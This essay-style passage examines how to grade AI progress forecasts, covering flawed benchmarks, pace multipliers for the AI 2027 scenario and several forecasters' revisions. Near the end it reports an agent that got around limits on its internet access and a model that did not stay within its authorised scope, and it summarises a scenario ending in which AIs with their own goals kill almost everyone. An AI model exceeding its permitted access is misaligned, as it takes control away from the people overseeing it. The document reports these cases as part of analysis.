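Whether a score near the top of SWE-bench Verified's scale meets a forecast tells us little about coding ability. The AI Digest survey's median forecast of 88% looks slightly too optimistic beside the actual 80.9%. But in February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 82 problems, or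 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a model that hadn't seen the problems in training couldn't score above about 84%, let alone reach 88%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would push their scores up.

Whether a model has reached a milestone can depend on the software used to test it. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently an AI learns to handle unfamiliar puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", software around the model that rival developers can't use, and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral standard software. Astra would therefore reach a 90% milestone only with the adapter. The neutral software is better for comparing Astra with other models. If the milestone is about what any AI system can do, the higher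 score should count, provided the adapter doesn't contain help specific to the test.

Evaluators sometimes change the problems in a benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. In September Astra scored 97.6% on the new version of that tier, missing only one problem. The same number of correct answers would be 84% of the original 50. A forecaster who had predicted 90% would be right on the new version and might have been wrong on the old one. The corrected set is the better measure of mathematical ability, but people can agree on that much more easily before they know the score.

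### A protocol for the verdict

1. Before the deadline, write down which models count, the tasks, the success rate and the treatment of cheating. Add a rule for set-ups, another for corrected tests, and the names of two evaluators.
2. Check that the test can register a success. Nobody should have relied on tasks that are reliable up to 16 hours to confirm a horizon of 160.
3. Set the date of the verdict several months after the deadline. METR added Mythos to its chart in May, and OpenAI's latest figures for March came out in November.
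4. Apply the original rule and record the result, even if the rule now looks poor. Record the results of any better measure separately.
5. Where the wording left a choice open, try each reasonable reading. Record "reached" or "missed" if they all agree.
6. If they disagree, or if the evaluator rejects its own measurement, record "cannot be determined" and say what evidence would settle the matter. Neither side should count the milestone in its favour until that evidence appears.

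## Measuring the pace of progress against a forecast

A forecaster should react very differently to a milestone that misses its date by a month and one that misses it by a decade. If a forecast gives numbers for many dates, anyone can work out how much of the predicted progress has happened so far, and so how fast progress is compared with the forecast. The AI Futures Project does this with its own scenario, AI 2027.

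### What AI 2027 describes

The project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional leading company called OpenBrain. A panel beside the story shows figures that change with the story's date as the reader scrolls.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents can order a meal online but are unreliable, and the best model scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified |
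| Late 2025 | OpenBrain trains a model that is especially good at helping with AI research |
| Early 2026 | AI makes AI software progress 1.5 times as fast |
| End of 2026 | That speed-up reaches 1.9x |
| Early 2027 | AI comes close to fully automating coding, and China steals OpenBrain's model |
| Rest of 2027 | AI improves itself until it is superintelligent |
| 2028 | Robots build more robots, and industry grows explosively |
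| 2030 | In one of two endings, AIs with goals of their own kill almost everyone |

In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and ends up with AI that does what people want, though nobody there could be confident of that beforehand.

Lifland told AXRP that plenty of people had described particular things that could happen with AI, but hardly anyone had worked through a whole future scenario. A concrete story gives others something to disagree with and feels more real to readers than an abstract argument. But almost every detail in it is unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20% chance to the specific goals the AIs have in the story.

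The authors also didn't just pick the most likely event for each month. An extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month has a 63% chance of happening within 33 months, but a story made only of each month's most likely event would leave it out.

2027 was close to each author's most likely single year for the arrival of superintelligence, but many readers took it for their median. Some authors had later medians, and even Kokotajlo's had moved somewhat later by publication. The most likely year tends to come before the median in forecasts like these, because superintelligence could arrive decades later than expected but not decades earlier. For example, someone could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still have a median of 2031.

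Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the AI 2027 scenario has one in March 2027. The scenario's date is 23 months after publication and his is about 63 months after, so steady progress toward his median would be only 0.37 times as fast as the scenario. A grade of 0.6x would therefore mean that AI progress was slower than in AI 2027 but faster than one of its main authors expected.

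### Calculating the multiplier

The method comes from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measure:

1. Take its value in April 2025, when the scenario starts.
2. Find the value that the scenario gives for a later date.
3. Find the actual value at the time of the check, and when the world reached it.
4. Find when the scenario reached that same value, interpolating between its dated figures if necessary.
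5. Divide the scenario's elapsed time by the real elapsed time.

pace multiplier = months the scenario took to reach a value / months the world took to reach it

OpenAI's valuation is easy to compare with the forecast. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication. Dividing the predicted time by the actual time gives a pace of about 0.4x. The project's own figure was 0.44x.

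The pace on SWE-bench Verified has to be interpolated because the actual score fell short of the forecast. The scenario starts at 72% and predicts 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score by then was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. If the predicted score rises in a straight line, it reaches 74.5% after 2.5/13 of the period, so actual progress was about 0.19x the predicted pace.

That number depends heavily on the date of the check. By the end of 2025, the best score was 80.9%. If mid-2025 means August, the scenario reaches 80.9% after about 2.7 months. Actual progress took almost eight months, so the pace was roughly 0.35x. The benchmark's flawed tests may also partly explain the shortfall, since they could have put 85% out of reach however fast AI improved.

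### The February 2026 grading

When the project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress on quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the pace in the scenario.

| Measure | Scenario | Reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | about 0.2x |
| 80% time horizon | two different curves | METR's measurements | 1.04x or 0.66x |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly above 1x |
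| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | reached in October 2025 | 0.44x |
| Speed-up of AI software research | higher from the start | the project's estimate | 0.17x |
| Computing power | many separate figures | partly estimated | mostly near 1x |

The main uncertainty about computing power was the size of the largest training run. The forecasters' best guess was that no run had yet clearly surpassed the one for GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025, but they were very unsure because companies disclose so little.

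The 65% is an average of category averages, and it could be anywhere from 58% to 66% depending on the kind of average used. If each prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The difference arises because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. If those seven had averaged 1x, the other eight would have needed to average about 0.53x for the overall mean to be 75%.

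The AI Futures Project prefers to weight the categories because its forecasters are mostly unsure how much capability a given amount of computation produces, and they can track capability directly. This is sensible, since a company can build every data centre on schedule and still get disappointing models. But the whole gap between 65% and 84% then comes from a judgement about how much each category matters.

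### One time horizon, two grades

The prediction for METR's 80% time horizon gets two grades because the project published two versions of it. The graph that many people saw in April 2025 contained an error. The corrected version is a central path among the model's simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

The graph with the error rises faster, so it reaches any given time horizon earlier. About ten months after publication, the best real model had a time horizon that the corrected curve reaches after 10.4 months (1.04x the forecast pace), but that the original graph reaches after only 6.6 months (0.66x).

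The corrected curve is better for judging whether the scenario's dates still hold, since it shows the time horizons that lead to a superhuman coder on the scenario's date. The 0.66x figure is a fairer measure of how well the forecast readers were given has held up. The project reports both and says its newer model would have given a result between the two.

The two models' paths also differ widely by the end of 2026. The 80% horizon is then about three working weeks on the old model's path and about a year on a path drawn by hand with the newer AI Futures Model. These are four doublings apart, so the same measurement that December could be ahead of the old path and far behind the newer one.

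### When the starting value was wrong

The lowest grade, 0.17x for the speed-up of AI research, is also the most misleading. The authors wrote the scenario before METR published its experiment in which AI slowed experienced developers down. They later concluded that they had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, and that it only reached their estimate by the end of the year.

Suppose a scenario has the speed-up rising from 1.25x to 1.55x over ten months, while in reality it rises from 1x to 1.3x over the same ten months. The real gain equals the predicted one, but the scenario reaches 1.3x after 1.7 months, so the pace multiplier is 1.7 / 10, or 0.17x.

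Replying to a reader, the AI Futures Project suggested that this "arguably" makes the grade unfairly harsh. For a forecast of future growth, the rate of gain matters more than the level, and 0.17x understates that rate. The lower level still matters, because AI has further to go before it automates research. It would be best to report the error in the starting value separately and measure the pace from the corrected value.

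### The August 2026 regrade

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimated pace of progress to between 70 and 90% of the scenario's. Some of the increase was due to revenue moving further ahead of the scenario and valuations catching up with it by spring.

The forecasters also changed the list of predictions. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because those were old. They left out the computing budget of the leading Chinese company because they had too little data on it. They split the speed-up of AI research into two figures, one for models the public can use and one for companies' internal models.

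Changes like these can move the average even if the pace in each category stays the same. If five categories average 0.65x and one of them, at 0.2x, is dropped, the other four average 0.76x. Comparing 65% in February with 70 to 90% in August therefore can't show that progress sped up. That would require a second August figure, calculated with February's list.

The scenario's largest error stayed in the calculation and lowered the result. It concerned how prominent AI would become with the public, as measured by a survey that showed no change. A reader pointed out that public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. Such an item belongs in a grade of the scenario but not in an estimate of when its later events will happen.

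By then, the authors thought the story's early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had held up very well, but the next one, "China Wakes Up", had not. As far as they knew, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects or made computing power a top priority. The story's prediction that China would lag by about six months was close to the Epoch index's estimate of about four.

### Turning a pace into a date

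In AI 2027, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence runs from about 21 months to about 33 months after April 2025. Dividing both intervals by the multiplier gives new start and end dates, again counted from April 2025.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1x (the scenario) | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 0.9x | March 2027 | May 2028 |
| 0.84x | May 2027 | July 2028 |
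| 0.75x | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65x | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 0.58x | April 2028 | January 2030 |

The calculation assumes that the lag grows in proportion to time. At 0.65x, the world was 3.5 months behind the forecast after ten months and would be 11 months behind by the start of the takeoff. If the forecast was instead wrong only about the starting point, the lag would stay at 3.5 months and the takeoff would begin in the spring of 2027.

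The successive checks allow a rough test of the forecast. An early one, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found in autumn 2025 that progress was about a month behind the forecast.

| Check | Months since April 2025 | Pace | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 6 | about 0.8x | 1 |
| February 2026 | 10 | 0.65x | 3.5 |
| August 2026 | 16 | 0.7x to 0.9x | 1.6 to 4.8 |

If the lag had stayed at 3.5 months after February, the August pace would have been 0.78x. If the lag had grown in proportion to elapsed time, the pace would have been 0.65x, below the whole August range. The fixed lag fits better, but this is weak evidence because each check used a different list of predictions.

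A lag could also grow more than proportionally. The AI Futures Project expected this in February because it thought training computation and research staff would grow more slowly in later years. It set its newer model to produce a takeoff on the 0.65x dates with steadily growing inputs, then added the slowdown, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model does not account for the possibility that AI will speed up chip design, which would bring those dates forward.

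So the February grade could fit a takeoff starting in spring 2027, late 2027 or mid-2028, depending on why progress had fallen behind the forecast. Anyone who converts a pace into a date needs to say which explanation they accept.

### Verdicts on *Situational Awareness*

Reviewers of *Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, have given a verdict on each claim instead of measuring the pace of progress against it. Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and expected trillion-dollar computing clusters and a US government AGI project.

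| Claim in *Situational Awareness* | Verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | on track |
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | on track |
| Investment heads towards a trillion dollars | on track, ahead of his projections |
| Freely available models fall behind, leaving the US a lasting lead | wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | open |
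| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | open |
| An intelligence explosion happens between 2027 and 2029 | too early |
| Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage in the 2030s | too early |

Verdicts can grade forecasts that turned out backwards, which a positive speed multiplier can't describe. Aschenbrenner predicted that freely available models would fade, but they stayed within months of the best proprietary ones. The verdict against this claim depends on how one reads it. If he meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary, he was right. The reviewer chose the broader reading because the essay's policy advice needs it, and specified that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the question. The AI 2027 gradings have no such rule.

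For quantities, a verdict hides too much. In March 2026 an earlier review called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, since he had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the most generous count was $60 billion. If revenue triples every year, going from 60 to 100 takes less than six months. The prediction would then come true around September 2026, about three months late on a forecast made two years ahead, for a pace of about 0.9x. "Miss" is a strange word for that. (Language models did much of the research for both reviews.)

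Neither approach works for the claims that matter most. Half of the verdicts in the table are "open" or "too early", including those on AGI, the intelligence explosion and superintelligence.

### Authors as their own graders

Authors who grade their own forecast know best what they meant, but they also choose the curve, the weights, the list and how to read every vague sentence. In February, those choices could move the result for time horizons from 0.66x to 1.04x and the overall result from 58% to 84%. A grader who wanted the scenario to look good could have reported 84% using only accurate numbers.

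The AI Futures Project chose a headline estimate near the bottom of its range and published the alternatives. Outside assessments were sometimes more favorable. *Checking in on AI-2027* called the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated", although the project later rated its SWE-bench prediction for the same months surprisingly poor. The project's incentives are also mixed. By February its members expected later dates than the scenario's, so a finding of slow progress agreed with what they already thought.

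The qualitative grades deserve more suspicion because there were no numbers to check them against. The AI Futures Project judged most of these predictions to be on pace. Several paragraphs about how companies train models were already true when the scenario came out, and the authors acknowledge that predicting them was easy. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the authors put the real leader zero to two months ahead. A reader objected that they hadn't named the leader, which makes the grade impossible to check.

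An independent grader would remove only some of these problems, since somebody still has to choose the list. Scoring many forecasters on the same events helps more. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself over 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress, researchers had underestimated it somewhat, and his own forecasts had also been too slow. Company leaders were mostly the only group that had been too optimistic, and reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

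That rule amounts to a pace of 0.33x to 1x. Amodei's prediction about code falls near the bottom of that range. He said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. At Anthropic it took 14 to 20 months, so even measured against six months, the pace was 0.3x to 0.43x.

### What early accuracy can show

AI 2027 made its mid-2025 predictions in spring 2025, a few months ahead, when the models concerned were already in development. Anyone who extended recent trends would have got most of them roughly right, including people who expected no takeoff for decades. The scenario diverges from those people's expectations in 2027, when AI takes over AI research. A score of 0.65x or even 1x on the months before then is weak evidence about whether automated research would lead to superintelligence within a year.

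In February, the AI Futures Project guessed that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. The speed-up of AI research should be the most informative measure, because it drives the scenario's later chapters, but it also has the worst data.

### Two checks in November 2026

The measure of AI-caused acceleration went from the scenario's worst result to its best in nine months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put it five months ahead of AI 2027. They derived an AI-caused speed-up of 1.7x from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

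METR's figure of 1.7x covers all AI progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs, while the scenario's figure of 1.9x by the end of 2026 covers only software progress. If larger training runs account for a third of progress, as Greenblatt estimates, and AI doesn't speed up that part, an overall 1.7x requires software progress to be about 2.05 times as fast, which is ahead of the scenario.

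If the overall acceleration is 1.3x, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives a software speed-up of only about 1.35x, less than the scenario has in early 2026. By this measure, the world could be well ahead of AI 2027 or more than half a year behind it.

If the world is five months ahead after 19 months, its pace is about 1.26x. In February the grade was 0.17x, which put the world less than two months into the scenario. Taken literally, the two grades mean the world covered 22 months of the scenario in nine months. Some of that may be real acceleration, but most probably comes from a misjudged starting value, a new source of evidence and a switch to a single company that may be ahead of the rest.

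Naam compared the scenario with a different kind of evidence that month and came to the opposite conclusion. By his calculation, the 80% time horizon of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than the one in AI 2027, so by his measure real progress was behind the scenario and falling further behind.

Both results could be right, since one concerns how fast Anthropic's models are improving and the other concerns which jobs OpenAI's agents can finish. But if the pace of AI research has doubled, time horizons on real work should lengthen within months. If they don't, either METR's estimate was too high or the gains aren't reaching ordinary work.

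Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that even the higher estimate supports the end of the scenario. He had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but later thought that more computation for experiments was a likely cause of the acceleration, which would mean AI accounted for less of it. He also argues that faster AI research is evidence only about the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence late often accept that AI will automate its own development, but they think progress will then stall for lack of data from other fields. METR did not measure whether such a stall is likely.

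## Revising the forecast after the check

After a check, the forecaster has to decide how far to move the forecast. Once the results are in, anyone can find reasons to keep a date they already believe in. After the two November checks, someone who expects AGI in 2028 could cite the speed-up at Anthropic, and someone who expects it in 2045 could cite the slow growth in the jobs OpenAI's agents can finish. Forecasters can guard against this by deciding before a check how far each possible result would move their forecast.

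### Planned revisions

In a November 2025 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt gave powerful AI a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027. He also described four ways 2026 might go and how he and Anthropic should each respond.

| Progress in 2026 | Greenblatt's planned revision | What he thought Anthropic should do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the fast timeline through June | Much earlier dates | Become somewhat more confident |
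| Faster than he expected, but slower than that timeline | Earlier dates | Probably move to later dates |
| About what he expected | Slightly later dates | Admit the error and rely more on trends |
| Clearly slower | Later dates | Make an even larger change |

If progress landed between the two expectations, Greenblatt would shift to an earlier forecast and Anthropic should shift to a later one. The same evidence can move two forecasts in opposite directions because each forecaster compares it with what they had expected.

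He was most specific about the fast outcome. If by June AI was making research engineers about three times faster and usually completing several-week tasks, he would give powerful AI a 15% chance by early 2027, 25% by mid-2028 and 50% by the start of 2031. He expected the last steps to be the hardest, so seven months of progress on an extraordinary schedule would raise his early-2027 forecast only from 6% to 15%, which multiplies the odds by 2.8.

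The outcome he thought most likely would have moved his dates slightly later, but he also saw a small chance of an outcome that would have moved them much earlier. A forecaster's planned revisions, weighted by their probabilities, should average out to the present forecast, since someone who expects to lengthen a forecast on average could do so straight away. If they don't, either the plan or the forecast is wrong. Suppose he gave the fast outcome a 10% chance. His 6% is then the weighted average of the 15% he would move to after that outcome and the 5% he would move to otherwise.

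Forecasters can also say in advance how new data would change their confidence. A reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog predicted that another year of data would probably make the forecasters slightly more confident if their dates stayed the same or moved earlier. If the dates moved later, they might become less confident, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years, and computing power and staff grow more slowly in those years.

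### What Greenblatt hadn't expected

The June test never clearly favoured the fast timeline, but by then Greenblatt had already revised his forecast for another reason. In 2025 he had moved towards later dates, deciding that full automation of AI research within three years was about half as likely as he had thought before (Redwood Research, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). Early in 2026, mostly in February, he moved back, raising his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, according to Redwood Research. His more exact figure is 26%, which doubles the odds. He still thought full automation would more likely than not come after 2030.

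Part of his surprise came from the models. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 beat his expectations, which he could have put down to normal variation. But he then raised his expectations, and Opus 4.6 beat those too.

Greenblatt had also been wrong about how much the kind of task matters. Some large software tasks, such as rewriting an existing program to run faster, are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He had expected time horizons on these to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they seemed to be about 20 times as long, and he found a factor well over 100 plausible. Opus 4.6 has a METR horizon of about 12 hours, so a factor of 4 gives 48 hours and a factor of 20 gives 240 hours, or six working weeks. His direct estimate for the models publicly available on 1 March was somewhere between a month and several years.

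These horizons are for 50% success. For the end of 2026, he expected horizons of years to decades on such tasks at 50% success, but only hours or days at 90%.

Greenblatt thinks he underestimated the gap partly because he had overlooked that easy checking helps in two ways. A company can train its models on easily checked tasks, and a model can check its own work as it goes. When the company can score the result but the AI can't easily check it, performance seems much closer to that on hard-to-check work, which suggests that the model's own checking matters more than the training.

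Greenblatt tested AI agents himself, using software he had written to coordinate several of them. He gave them two software projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years, along with guidance that took him an hour or two to write. They did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On a hard AI research problem, where people had already optimised the existing solution, they made a few days to a little over a week of progress. They were bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue.

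Most AI research is more like that problem than like the software projects, so Greenblatt expected AI that excels at easily checked software tasks to speed up AI research only moderately.

He also counted other evidence against earlier dates. AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its ability to work through long tasks. He suspected that judgement comes mainly from *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He also suspected that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. He doubted that better supporting software would do much to close the gap between the two kinds of task. If he is right, METR's shorter horizons reflect real limits of the models.

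Greenblatt still moved his forecast to earlier dates, partly because he had thought these tasks were too hard for the AI of early 2026. They had also given him a real example of superexponential growth sooner than he had expected. Doubling the odds seems a reasonable response to evidence that was strong but came from the work that suits AI best. He didn't regard the new numbers as settled, and had moved somewhat back towards later dates in the week before publishing them.

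### Further along or faster

A surprising result can mean that AI is closer to the endpoint than the forecast assumed, or that it is progressing faster. If the time horizon is 12 hours, the threshold is one work-year and the horizon doubles every four months, the remaining 7.4 doublings take 30 months. If the true horizon is 24 hours, there is one less doubling to go and the wait falls to 26 months. If the horizon is 12 hours but doubles every three months, the wait falls to 22 months. Correcting the starting point shortens the wait by four months however distant the threshold is, while the faster pace shortens it by a quarter.

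Greenblatt revised both his estimate of how advanced AI already was and his forecast of how fast it would progress. The long horizons on easily checked tasks meant AI was further along than he had thought. Separately, he had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 and now expected it to be a decent amount faster, partly because he thought companies were about to train much larger models.

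He warns against counting the same news twice. More useful AI speeds up AI research, but his forecast already included faster progress as AI came closer to automating that research. Reaching a stage early means that the acceleration he expected at that stage also comes early. It is a reason to expect more acceleration only if AI helps more at that stage than he had assumed.

After the jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview, the forecast depends heavily on whether progress has permanently sped up or will return to its old pace. The LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* converts the jump into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months, which would take it from about 12 hours to 87. Reaching a work-year from there takes another 4.5 doublings. If progress has permanently become three times as fast, as the post suggests it might have, each doubling would take one month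 instead of three, and the time horizon would reach a work-year in less than five months. At the old pace, it would take nearly 14 months.

One release isn't enough to distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change of pace, but the next release can help. Wiblin observes that Anthropic's next model after Mythos returned to the old rate of progress, which makes a one-time jump more likely. The size of that jump is also uncertain, because METR could confirm only that Mythos had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

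Another mistake is to treat the time between two median dates as the expected wait between the two events. Greenblatt told Patel that he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031 and AI that beats all humans on the job around 2033. But he said that once he saw the first, he would expect the second within about a year. Suppose each of two steps is equally likely to take one, two or six years, regardless of how long the other takes. The median for each step is two years, but the median for both together is seven, because there are two chances of a long delay. Once the first step is complete, the median wait for the second is two years, not the five years between the two medians.

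### How other forecasters moved

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list their past median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project moved these dates a year and a half earlier in April 2026, and the last row of the table subtracts that amount.

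| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In 2025, Kokotajlo pushed his dates back as events fell behind the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland pushed his back in July because the team had corrected its timelines model and METR had found that AI slowed developers down. He pushed them back again in November because of early results from the new timelines model. Much of his four-year shift therefore came from improving his own calculations, so it does not show that AI progress had slowed by that much.

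Several newspapers made a different mistake in January 2026 by comparing the earlier forecast's most likely year, 2027, with the new model's output or Kokotajlo's new median. This made the revision look larger than it was, since Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years. Lifland and colleagues complained that some articles also implied they had once been confident of 2027.

The forecasters changed their forecasts in April 2026 mostly because of faster progress in coding. New models had kept to the fast trend in time horizons, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that automated AI research would come soon. Lifland's median for an Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, a slightly larger change than Kokotajlo's.

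Kokotajlo had changed two inputs. He cut the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he cut the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a simple calculation that starts from that April's 1.5-hour record and keeps the doubling time constant, the faster doubling alone moves the forecast about 18 months earlier, and the lower requirement alone about 9. Together they move it 24 months earlier, somewhat more than his median actually moved.

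In 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast dates for AGI earlier. Even so, his median in April 2026 was still a little over three years away, as it had been in April 2025.

The August revision was small. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his date only one month earlier to account for progress at 75% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland put his date later than the model's to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in 2025 and was glad he had. Their co-author Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

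Wiblin went through the year's evidence and asked whether each item had surprised him. The doubling of time horizons every four months impressed him but didn't change his dates, because he had expected it. Useful agents arrived about a year before he would have guessed, which moved his dates earlier, as did the growth in revenue and the falling importance of inference costs. AI's continuing trouble with messy work was evidence for later dates. In January he would have been "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027. By July he found it imaginable for that year and plausible for 2028.

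On the forecasting site Metaculus, the date for "weakly general AI", a less demanding milestone than the ones above, instead moved later over the same year and stood at August 2028 in late July. This change alone doesn't show that forecasters saw evidence of slower progress. If they think an event has the same chance of happening in every month, their median moves one month later with each month that passes without it. A date can also move later because nobody has run the tests that a question requires.

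### Whether a median of 2050 makes sense

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. They also expected METR's longest 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by December, but a model reached 3.1 hours in May. On a logarithmic scale, that is nearly nine tenths of the growth they expected by December.

The experts clearly underestimated this measure, but that doesn't make their 2050 date for AGI inconsistent. Their forecast for December implies about seven months per doubling. At that pace there would be about 41 doublings between April 2026 and 2050, enough to take 1.5 hours to more than a billion years of work. Nobody thinks AGI requires that, so the date must be based on something other than steady growth in time horizons. The experts may expect growth to slow, or doubt that success on METR's tasks translates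 to other jobs.

The survey's endpoint is also demanding, because AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Slow progress in just one occupation can delay it. The median of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%.

Experts should still take the surprise in May into account. An expert who believed in seven-month doublings should now expect AI to handle software tasks sooner, and should bring forward their date for AGI if they saw software as one of the obstacles. An expert who thinks the obstacle is messy work can keep their date but should name a result that would change it, such as Wiblin's example of AI-run shops that make a profit in competition with people. Keeping the same date after repeated underestimates, without naming such a result, is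 as bad as keeping an early date after repeated missed milestones.

### Misses and excuses

As Greenblatt pointed out, a well-calibrated 50% forecast has a substantial chance of being wrong. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, that alone is weak evidence about the reliability of a forecaster who gave it even odds. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable, in which case half of the events they call 50% likely happen, or overconfident, in which case only a tenth do. One failure lowers the chance that the forecaster is reliable from 50% to 36%. Five failures lower it to 5% if the events are independent. Milestones from a single forecast tend to fail together, so each additional failure is weaker evidence.

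Missed milestones can be stronger evidence than a missed endpoint. The reconstructed timeline required AI to be doing most of a research engineer's work well before 2027, so if the forecast was on course, it would be very surprising if AI could not do that work by then. This is why Greenblatt thought even his own median outcome for 2026 would "pretty dramatically falsify" Anthropic's view.

Forecasters can usually explain a missed prediction by saying that the test was flawed, the company was slow to use its own models, or a breakthrough is still on the way. Any of these explanations may be true, and Greenblatt allowed that failed intermediate predictions need not move a forecast much later if stronger evidence points the other way. But he would keep more trust in people who had made such predictions and admitted that they failed.

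Forecasters who excuse misses tend to overlook that this also undermines their successes as evidence. If someone would have kept the forecast whatever happened in 2026, then every possible outcome was about as likely on their view as on a rival's, so by Bayes' rule they can't claim support from a year that matched the forecast.

A useful explanation for a delay implies something that others can check soon. If a forecaster blames a six-month delay on late chips, the milestone should arrive about six months late, once the chips are running. If it still hasn't arrived by then and the forecaster blames something else, the forecast should move later by more than the length of the delay, because the first explanation has failed as well as the original forecast.

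### Deliberate slowdowns

Companies sometimes choose not to reach a milestone that they could reach. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. In late September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training and testing its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

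A forecaster should allow for such pauses, but only for about as much delay as they could have caused. If the time horizon doubles every four months, two weeks without progress leaves it about 8% shorter than it would have been. That can't explain a milestone that AI missed by a factor of ten. One company's pause doesn't stop its rivals, and a shelved release delays only milestones measured on public models.

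It can be hard to tell whether a slowdown was deliberate. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI chose to hold it back, but a model that exceeds its instructions is also worse at an employee's job. Halstead says such problems could become the main obstacle to an Automated Coder. If so, some of the delay is technical and belongs in the forecast.

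Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its documentation implied that the dates allowed for government intervention, but the forecasters had hardly thought about it, and some assumed they didn't. They now think a forecast that assumes no slowdowns is more informative.

Forecasting technical progress and government intervention separately can reveal disagreements that don't show up in an overall forecast. Suppose someone gives full automation of AI research a 50% chance by the end of 2028 if nobody intervenes, and thinks there is a 20% chance that governments will prevent it until later. Their overall forecast is 40%. Someone else could also reach 40% by expecting slower technical progress and no intervention.

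The separation matters especially for this group because its members are campaigning for a slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, and that his team had just published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for the US and China to delay superintelligence until about 2040. The team put the chance of something like the plan happening at 5 to 20%. If the team's forecast dates allowed for political intervention, a delay brought about by its campaign would look like a forecasting error.

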